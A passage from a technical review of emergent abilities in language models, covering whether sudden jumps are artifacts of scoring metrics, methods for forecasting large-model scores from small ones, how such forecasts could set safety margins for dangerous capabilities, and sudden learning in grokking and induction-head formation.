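| 0.80 | 2 | 11% | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 9.1 |

Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 percentage points to the score for the whole task when p is 0.50, but more than six when p is 0.95. The expected number of wrong steps, k(1 − p), falls linearly as p rises.

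Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.50 completes the ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, so it will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. If a model fails all 100 questions, we can conclude only that p is below about 0.70 (at 95% confidence).

We can apply the same reasoning in reverse to GPT-3's addition scores. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. By this estimate, per-digit accuracy had already risen by more than 20 points before the jump. It still rose steeply between the last two models, by about 13 points per doubling of compute.

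A multiple-choice question has only one answer to get right, so pᵏ doesn't apply. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps on these tests to a different feature of the scoring, which gives a model full credit if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. A slight rise in that probability can therefore flip the model's score on a question.

### Three tests of the argument

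Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved steadily with model size. They also kept the strict scoring but generated more test questions, and found that every model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as pᵏ predicts.

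They then turned to published results. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence by the breakthroughness formula. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. The researchers also had access to LaMDA's outputs, so they re-scored tasks on which its performance had jumped. When they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, the jumps disappeared.

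For the third test, they tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, a metric they defined for the test, rose sharply. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters but jumped when they had to get several in a row right. A third kind of network showed the same pattern with sets of up to five handwritten digits.

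The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, named their work an outstanding paper. Stanford HAI, their university's institute for human-centred AI, was less careful than they were and suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists were not convinced that the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

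### Thresholds under continuous metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores stayed near chance. But on three of those tasks, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where the score jumped. They also rescored three tasks with every metric BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

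This second result is weaker than it looks, because some partial-credit metrics are steep too. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of BLEU, which measures the overlap between an answer and a reference text. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer scores zero.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted performance on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), scores stayed at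 chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval analysis with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option, and found the same threshold. They didn't do this for the word problems, which require a fully correct final answer, so pᵏ could still explain some of the shape of those curves.

Du and colleagues argue that the improvement in Brier score before the threshold was not a gain in ability. On a four-option test where each option is correct equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the correct answers. A Brier score can therefore fall just because a model has become less overconfident. By their reading of the LaMDA plots, only the largest model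 beat the score for uniform guessing, which would mean that the ability did appear late.

Wei and colleagues had similarly found that the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew, and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. A smooth metric may therefore measure something other than the ability being studied.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, though, not a vertical jump. In their definition, performance is zero while the loss is above the threshold, then rises as the loss falls further. Such a curve can have a reasonable Lipschitz constant, but a developer can't estimate that constant from the flat part. They trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, and all of them stayed near chance on these four tests. A Gaussian process fitted to flat scores like these can give misleading predictions.

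### How much the smoother plots show

Berti and colleagues accept that metrics matter but dispute several of the plots in the Schaeffer paper. They object to token edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, it has made only one token error, but the answer is wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the plots from the larger test sets use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a jump from under 10% to nearly 100% look like part of a steady trend.

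For safety margins, they are right about the axis, because a margin is measured in points and a logarithmic plot makes the last and most dangerous part of the rise look small. The objection to edit distance seems less serious, because a warning signal doesn't have to measure arithmetic well, as long as it rises before the ability does and the developer knows how the two are related.

Berti and colleagues also consider the cutoff for emergence too strict. By their account, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a curve as emergent only if its breakthroughness score exceeded 100. A series of models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a test would have a breakthroughness of only 8.5. On any test scored from 0 to 100%, a breakthroughness above 100 requires the typical step between successive models to be smaller than one point, so the cutoff excludes many curves that would alarm a safety team.

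Another problem with the smooth GPT-3 curves is that each has only four points. The last two models are 26-fold apart in compute, or 4.7 doublings, and nobody measured what happened between them.

More recent evidence has not settled the matter. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of open models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. None of 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition, although scores on some fell back among the largest models. But these curves are averages over many model families, and if each family jumps at a different size, the average will rise gradually. Gu and colleagues (2025), however, found sharp transitions in how well models learned invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text, even when they measured the loss. Other researchers have found that identically built models can fall into two clusters under continuous metrics too. Baherwani,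 Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, report that the probability of the correct token can jump between neighbouring snapshots of a single training run.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence. That seems a fair reading of the evidence.

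### Which curve a safety margin needs

Suppose that breaking into a network takes ten steps and an intruder who fails at any of them gets nothing. If the intruder has an independent probability p of completing each step, the expected damage depends on p¹⁰. A developer can report the average number of completed steps instead, which makes the graph smoother but doesn't change the probability of a break-in. For harms of this kind, the steep curve is the relevant one, even if it is an artifact of the metric in Schaeffer's sense.

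The per-step score can still be very useful. Say the current model succeeds at 80% of steps and therefore at 11% of whole tasks, the danger threshold is 35% of whole tasks, and the per-step score rises by 5 points with each doubling of compute. Three developers might handle this differently:

| What the developer uses | Assumed limit per doubling | Certified increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-task scores of the last two models (5.6% and 10.7%) | 5.1 points of whole-task success | 26-fold |
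| Whole-task score and the steepest slope that pᵏ allows | 50 points of whole-task success | 1.4-fold |
| Per-step score, converted with pᵏ | 5 points of per-step success | 4-fold |

The developer in the first row has mistaken the gentle slope early in the curve for the maximum slope. After a 16-fold increase, the model would succeed at every step, and so at every task. The method in the second row is safe but slow. It multiplies the per-step limit by k, because k·pᵏ⁻¹ is never greater than k. The developer in the third row knows that the threshold corresponds to a per-step score of 90%, and so can safely go two doublings, very nearly to the threshold.

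The developer in the third row needs two things that the scores alone don't provide. These are the limit of 5 points per doubling, which is an assumption about a Lipschitz constant, and the formula that links steps to whole tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent and say that pᵏ matches the observed curves only qualitatively. A qualitative match is enough to explain the shape of the curves but not to guarantee safety, which requires a true upper bound.

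If steps differ in difficulty but fail independently, the formula pᵏ, where p is the average success rate over the steps, won't underestimate whole-task success. Correlated errors are a more serious problem because they can make the formula's estimate too low. If a model completes all ten steps on 80% of targets and none on the rest, its per-step average and its whole-task success rate are both 80%, but the formula gives 11%.

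The link also depends on how people use the model. If an agent can notice a failed step and retry it once, its per-step success rate rises from 80% to 96%, assuming the attempts are independent. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 66%, with no change to the model. An attacker who can repeat the entire task 20 times, with an 11% chance of success each time, has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

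Measurement error also grows when per-step scores are converted to whole-task scores. Near p = 0.95, an uncertainty of one percentage point either way in the per-step score becomes a range of 54% to 66% for the whole task. On longer tasks the range can be wider.

### Smooth is not the same as predictable

Predictability is separate from smoothness and continuity, although Schaeffer and colleagues often describe the rescored curves as smooth, continuous and predictable, as though these properties came together. Water freezes abruptly but at a predictable temperature, while a gradual rise can still be unexpected.

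For example, the loss curves of Wei and colleagues improved well before the test scores did, but they could not use the curves to predict the scale at which an ability would appear. Du and colleagues come closer to a usable rule, because developers can forecast pretraining loss and could in principle calculate when a model will reach a loss of 2.2. But Du and colleagues learned that threshold from models that had already crossed it. It also applies only to their own training text and tokenizer, and a new dangerous ability might have a different threshold.

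A later paper led by Schaeffer, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), starts from the observation that researchers can predict pretraining loss well but have had much less success with specific abilities. To use a smooth score as a warning, a developer has to measure it while the dangerous ability is still rare, and must already know from abilities that have appeared how that score translates into success. Researchers who use only small models to forecast where a jump will occur are trying to work out that translation.

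## Forecasting large models from small ones

A developer who uses a safety margin to certify the next model is predicting, from smaller models, that a dangerous ability will stay below a threshold. Researchers make similar forecasts because full-sized training runs are too expensive to use as experiments. Some of these forecasts have covered a thousandfold increase in compute, for abilities that small models already had to some degree. For abilities still at chance level, the best-tested method has covered only a two- to fourfold increase.

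### From compute to loss to score

Many forecasters work in two stages, because pretraining loss follows a more regular trend than test scores do. The first stage predicts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + e.

The constant e is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training data become. The second stage converts loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

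accuracy = g + c/(1 + exp(k(loss − m))).

Here g is the score from guessing, c is the height of the rise, m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. The forecaster estimates all four constants from small models.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which took roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the 16. They measured loss as each model's error on the correct answers to the test questions. Over eight multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. On four of the tests, both errors were under 2 points.

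The table gives errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of the true value. The predictions in the third column start from the model's real loss, so their errors come only from the second stage.

| Test | Loss forecast | Accuracy from real loss | Both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
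| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, the errors added up. The forecast loss was too high and the forecast accuracy too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety margin. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and Winogrande out of their main eight because the scores were noisy. On those two, the errors partly cancelled, but a forecaster can't count on that.

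They also found that the second stage tended to be less accurate when the loss of their largest small model fluctuated between neighbouring snapshots (a correlation of 0.82). A developer can check for these fluctuations before training the large model and learn which forecasts to distrust, though not how wrong they will be.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues traced an added difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answer options. On about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions, the log-probability that a model gave the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options summed to 1, which made the score depend on the wrong options too, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy correlated even more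 weakly with compute.

To see why, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, because shifts in probability among the wrong options don't average out over a test. This can't explain errors in forecasting hacking skill, where a model has no list of options to choose from.

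### GPT-4

The best-known early success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Before training finished, it also registered predictions of GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

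The formula for the coding score was a power law in compute C:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k).

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so this method works only for problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

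A thousandfold extrapolation spans about ten doublings, far more than any other test-score forecast described here. But OpenAI set aside the problems most like a dangerous ability that has not yet appeared. Its technique of making many attempts at each problem is still useful, because it can reveal successes too rare for an ordinary test to catch.

The same report describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did better. Anyone who had extended the downward trend would have confidently certified a larger model. The Lipschitz rule would have been safer here because it allows for a rise even when recent scores have fallen.

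### Using other developers' models

Few developers train enough models to see a sharp transition clearly. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled 77 public models from 21 families and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores on eight standard tests. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, these numbers rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

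They then fitted sigmoids that predict a model's score on a harder task from its three numbers. For most tasks, they fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B and tested them on 30 others, one of which had 75 times as much. On four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the curves predicted well where the transition would occur, even though the models used for fitting did only slightly better than chance. They published the curves in May 2024, and when they checked them against 20 newer models that September, the forecasts for the emergent tasks were still accurate.

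The forecast for transcribing words into phonetic symbols did not match the later scores, possibly because the eight standard tests don't cover that skill well. When Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve for a test of AI agents to weaker models than before, it underestimated the stronger ones. They also tried forecasting from compute within a single model family, which usually required at least five models. Each of the two families they tried gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

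This last test is the closest to a developer's situation before training. The more successful forecasts used the large model's own scores on standard benchmarks, so that model had to be trained already. Such a forecast could still be useful after training, because a developer could run harmless benchmarks first and use the forecast to decide how secure the sandbox for the hacking test needs to be.

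### Making an ability appear early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled the harder case, in which every available model performs at chance. They fine-tuned small models on the task itself and found that these models began to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage of development. More fine-tuning examples moved the starting point further. They described each curve as flat up to an elbow and straight after it:

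score = B + A·max(E − loss, 0),

where B is the flat score, A is the slope and E is the loss at the elbow. They fitted E as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E = κ(log n)^α + C.

To forecast when an ordinary model would acquire the ability, they extrapolated n down to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

They fitted the formula to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the predicted elbow was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true one, which was their standard for success. They then removed the later snapshots to see how early they could have made the forecast. The method worked up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. These are best cases, because they count the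 earliest successful forecast. On GSM8K, a forecast that used more snapshots narrowly failed.

An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. For APPS, a difficult programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed 0.15 nats beyond the largest one, which had 70 billion parameters. They converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that conversion rate, a forecast could be off by more than a factor of two in model size and still count as a success. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the prediction against.

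They acknowledge that a fourfold extrapolation is far shorter than OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for abilities that had already emerged. The method aims to predict when a capability will start to rise, but a safety margin depends just as much on how steeply it rises afterwards.

### What scores near the floor leave open

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose that a score with no guessing follows a sigmoid in x, the number of doublings of compute since the first model:

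score = c/(1 + exp(−k(x − m))).

In a hypothetical example, two curves level off at c = 100%. The gentle one has k = 0.5 and its midpoint at 12 doublings, while the steep one has k = 1 and its midpoint at 8. A developer has tested three models, the largest at x = 4.

| Doublings of compute | Gentle curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tested) | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 2 (tested) | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 (tested) | 1.8% | 1.8% |
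| 6 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

On a test with 100 questions, the three models might answer 0, 0 and 2 correctly. That result favors the steep curve by less than two to one. If the middle model had got one question right, the result would have favored the gentle curve, by an even smaller ratio. Yet if the danger threshold is 20%, the gentle curve reaches it at about 38 times the compute of the largest tested model, and the steep curve at only about six times.

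The developer could tell these two curves apart with a test of several thousand questions. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, the developer would need about 4,000 questions just to show that the largest model was better than chance by two standard errors.

Even perfect measurements would leave a gap. Far below the midpoint, the formula is approximately

log(score) = log c − km + kx,

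which is a straight line. The data fix its slope, k, and its height, log c − km, but not c and m separately. Doubling the ceiling c and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/k gives the same line.

A sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope, ck/4. This is 12.5 points per doubling for the gentle curve and 25 for the steep one, while the slope among the tested models stays below one point per doubling on both. The constant is the number that matters most for safety, but it comes mainly from the user's assumptions, as does a Gaussian process's length scale when it is fitted to flat scores.

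Forecasters can constrain the curves they fit. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, and Ruan and colleagues restricted the height of the curve to between 80% and 100%. These constraints are reasonable for well-made exams, but they add information that did not come from the small models.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy to predict, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

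Small changes in method could alter the result. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which offered more answer options and differed in other details. On a reading test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text researchers used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues note that better techniques may overcome some of these problems. The 39% comes from one set of experiments, so it is not a general rate for AI abilities.

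Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much more regular results by keeping the training recipe fixed. They skipped the loss stage and predicted accuracy Q directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α,

after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. They forecast 12 tests for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted, and the average error was 2.0 points. The worst test was GSM8K, with an average error of 5.6 points. A more flexible formula had an average error of 2.5 points overall and 8.1 on GSM8K.

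Krajewski and colleagues report that this direct method extrapolated better than the two-stage method. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with direct forecasts missing by more than 30 points on average. The two groups used different formulas and extrapolated over different distances, so both can be right, but a developer with no larger model to check against would have struggled to know which formula to trust. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. That rule improves forecasts of familiar abilities but prevents any forecast of an ability that no model yet has.

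The first stage also has limits. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves extrapolated well to 268 million parameters, or about 64 times the compute if the training data grow in proportion. But this required searching 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and no trend was visible with only four combinations.

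When the researchers repeated the fit with independent sets of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, giving widely varying values for the irreducible loss. In a comparison of two network designs, one stayed ahead at every scale if both had the same irreducible loss, but the other eventually overtook it if each had its own.

They also point out that loss reliably predicts ability only while the training data stay the same. This seriously limits forecasts for frontier models, because developers change their data and post-training between generations. A forecast based on last year's data and training methods might not hold for the next model.

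### From a forecast to a margin

To use a forecast as a safety margin, a developer needs an upper limit on how far the next model's true score could exceed it. The developer can then certify the model if

forecast + error limit ≤ danger threshold.

The error limit replaces L·d(x, x′) in the Lipschitz rule, which could make the safety margin much smaller. An error of 5.6 points over a 6.7-fold increase in compute is about 2 points per doubling, whereas the worked example in the first section had to allow 15.

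The 5.6-point error is an average over the larger models on one test, GSM8K, so some individual errors were probably bigger. The overall average of 2.0 points does not offer much protection either. A developer who forecasts 45% against a threshold of 50% has a margin of more than twice that average, but if the forecast is too low by the typical GSM8K error, the model will still pass the threshold.

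Past forecasting errors could support a probabilistic limit on future errors, just as the slopes of earlier capability curves could support one on future slopes. With 12 tests, a new ability drawn at random from the same pool would have about an 8% chance of a larger average error than any of the 12. This estimate does not apply to a dangerous ability with scores near the floor, because Krajewski and colleagues chose established tests and left out scores near chance.

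Statistical intervals help only if the formula behind them is right. Ruan and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for several tasks, and the observed scores fell inside them. The intervals were appropriately wider where few models had scored above chance. But the researchers assumed a sigmoid, and a model trained in a new way might not follow the curve fitted to earlier models.

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A long public record of such forecasts, including the failures, would show how often they fall short and by how much. To support a safety margin for dangerous abilities, the record would have to include many forecasts made while all of a developer's models still scored near the floor.

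## Grokking and induction heads: sudden learning during training

A developer who distrusts forecasts from small models can instead test checkpoints saved while the large model trains. But an ability can stay near zero for most of a training run and then appear within a short stretch of it. In several well-studied cases, researchers later found that something inside the network had been changing gradually all along. Internal measurements might therefore give a warning that test scores do not.

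### Grokking in a small arithmetic network

Grokking is a network's sudden gain in accuracy on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) to divide numbers modulo 97, an arithmetic in which counting returns to 0 after 96. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of all possible equations.

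The model got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the half left out of training, it showed little improvement until step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only after nearly a million.

Tests at 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps would have given nearly the same score. But once the rise began, it took up to 900,000 steps, so a developer who tested every 10,000 steps would have had dozens of results during the rise. The score barely changed for more than six doublings of training time, then rose about 30 points per doubling.

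Power and colleagues had chosen settings that made the delay especially long. With more training data, accuracy on unseen equations rose more closely in step with accuracy on seen ones. On a related task, when the network trained on about 25–30% of the examples, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to reach 99% accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, five such cuts would make the time roughly five to eight times as long. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. The timing of the jump therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on the ability it is learning.

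### Gradual change under a sudden one

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted these pairs quickly but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to learn to add unseen ones.

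The network turned each number into a rotation. It represented a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and did the same for b. It then combined them with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and gave each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. With a single value of k, some wrong answer would still score 0.998, but the network added up the scores for five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer is at the peak of all five waves.

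Nanda and colleagues checked this by editing the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. They turned these edits into two progress measures, which they calculated throughout training:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, and so measures how well the rotation method works by itself.
- Excluded loss removes only the five frequencies and uses the training examples, and so measures how well the network does from memory.

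| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Excluded loss rises; restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling; weights shrink sharply |

Weight decay drives the change by constantly shrinking the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) during training. The rotation method fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the network gradually shifts towards it. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only when the memorised answers fade, after the method has been developing for 8,000 epochs.

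*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied how networks learn sparse parity problems. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer depends only on whether an odd or even number of k secret bits in the string are on. A learner that has found all but one of the secret bits still does no better than chance. For most of the networks, error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped rapidly, though in two of the wider designs it declined steadily from the start.

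During the flat stretch, a simple quantity was growing, namely the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|.

The researchers had a theoretical reason to look there. Even at the start, training pushes the weights attached to the secret bits slightly differently from the other weights, and repeated steps amplify the difference.

For an idealised network with k of at least 3, Barak and colleagues also proved that the share of training time spent at an error of 49% or more is at least 1 − C(n/k)^(1−k/2), where C is a constant. With k = 4, doubling n halves the maximum share of training time in which the network can improve from near-chance to perfect. On this task, a steepness limit estimated from small problems would be too low for large ones.

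### Induction heads in language models

The clearest example in language models involves induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. They are a type of attention head, the component that lets a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. This lets a model complete an unusual surname that appeared once earlier in the text, even if the surname was not in the training data. The mechanism normally takes two heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it, and the second uses those records to find the token that followed A.

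*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as the improvement in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this improvement was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed, so more than 60% of the final improvement appeared while the number of training tokens doubled. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there.

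To test whether induction heads caused the gain, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form them. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than they had without the change. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints per model and could not see how steeply in-context learning rose between them.

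The jump can be far larger on a narrower test. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured how much better small models from the public Pythia family predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. The advantage rose from 0.02 nats at 1.07 billion training tokens to 9.7 nats at about 2.1 billion, the next checkpoint examined. A Lipschitz constant estimated from the earlier checkpoints would have been too low by a factor of hundreds. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, since the measure is continuous.

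Yet the timing turns out to be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads start to form after about

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens, where B is the batch size (the number of text sequences per training step) and C is the length of each sequence. Predictions and observations had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch size delays the start by 55% in tokens.

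A developer could therefore know before a run when to save extra checkpoints. The steepness of the rise is less certain because it depends on the training text. Shorter sequences and fewer repeated word pairs made the rise more gradual, and induction heads did not form with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved for a minimal task that the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. This result would have been a poor guide to Aoyama and colleagues' language models, where longer sequences reduced the number of training steps required.

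### Does grokking happen in large-scale pretraining?

Power's network saw the same equations thousands of times, whereas a language model usually sees most of its training text about once. Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on five-digit addition. The network grokked when it trained on only 700 examples. With a constant supply of new examples, it didn't grok, because its performance on seen and unseen problems improved together. It still learned each digit of the answer abruptly, however. Large-scale pretraining could therefore produce sudden gains even if it never produces the long delay between memorizing and generalizing.

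In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the delay between memorisation and generalisation in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They treated a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low, and compared this with scores on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Different groups of data went through what they call local grokking at different times, so they found no single moment at which the model began to generalise. The groups that the model memorised later took longer to help with related test questions.

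These local curves are sharp partly because of how Li and colleagues sorted the test questions. They grouped questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly. The model must therefore have got every question in a group wrong at the previous checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump. They also used only 10 checkpoints from the whole run. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that the study has no separate validation set and that it fine-tuned the model before each test, so the gains may not come from pretraining alone.

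Muckatira and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters. They tested whether each model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For some pairs, the decisive phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. Across five grammatical patterns, the models generally reached 80% accuracy on those pairs before the others. In the main model, random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such a lag. The researchers had discarded one pattern that showed no lag, and their runs covered only the first 2,000 steps, but the results are reasonable evidence of delayed generalisation in ordinary pretraining. However, a delay alone doesn't show that accuracy jumped, which is what would use up a safety margin.

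Sudden jumps in learning may be common. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the overall loss into the losses on small groups of similar examples. They argue that breakthroughs occur frequently throughout training and that averaging the loss over all examples hides them.

### The analogy with phase transitions

Many of these researchers call the sudden change a phase transition, a term from physics. In a first-order transition, such as water freezing, density and other properties jump at a particular temperature, and the two phases can exist side by side. In a continuous transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms, the property falls to zero without a jump, but its slope at the critical temperature can be infinite.

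Strictly, only an infinitely large system can have such a break. Physicists calculate a property of a finite system by averaging over its possible states, each with a weight that varies smoothly with temperature, and the average then varies smoothly too. For a simple first-order transition between two phases in a system of N particles, the probability of finding it in the second phase is

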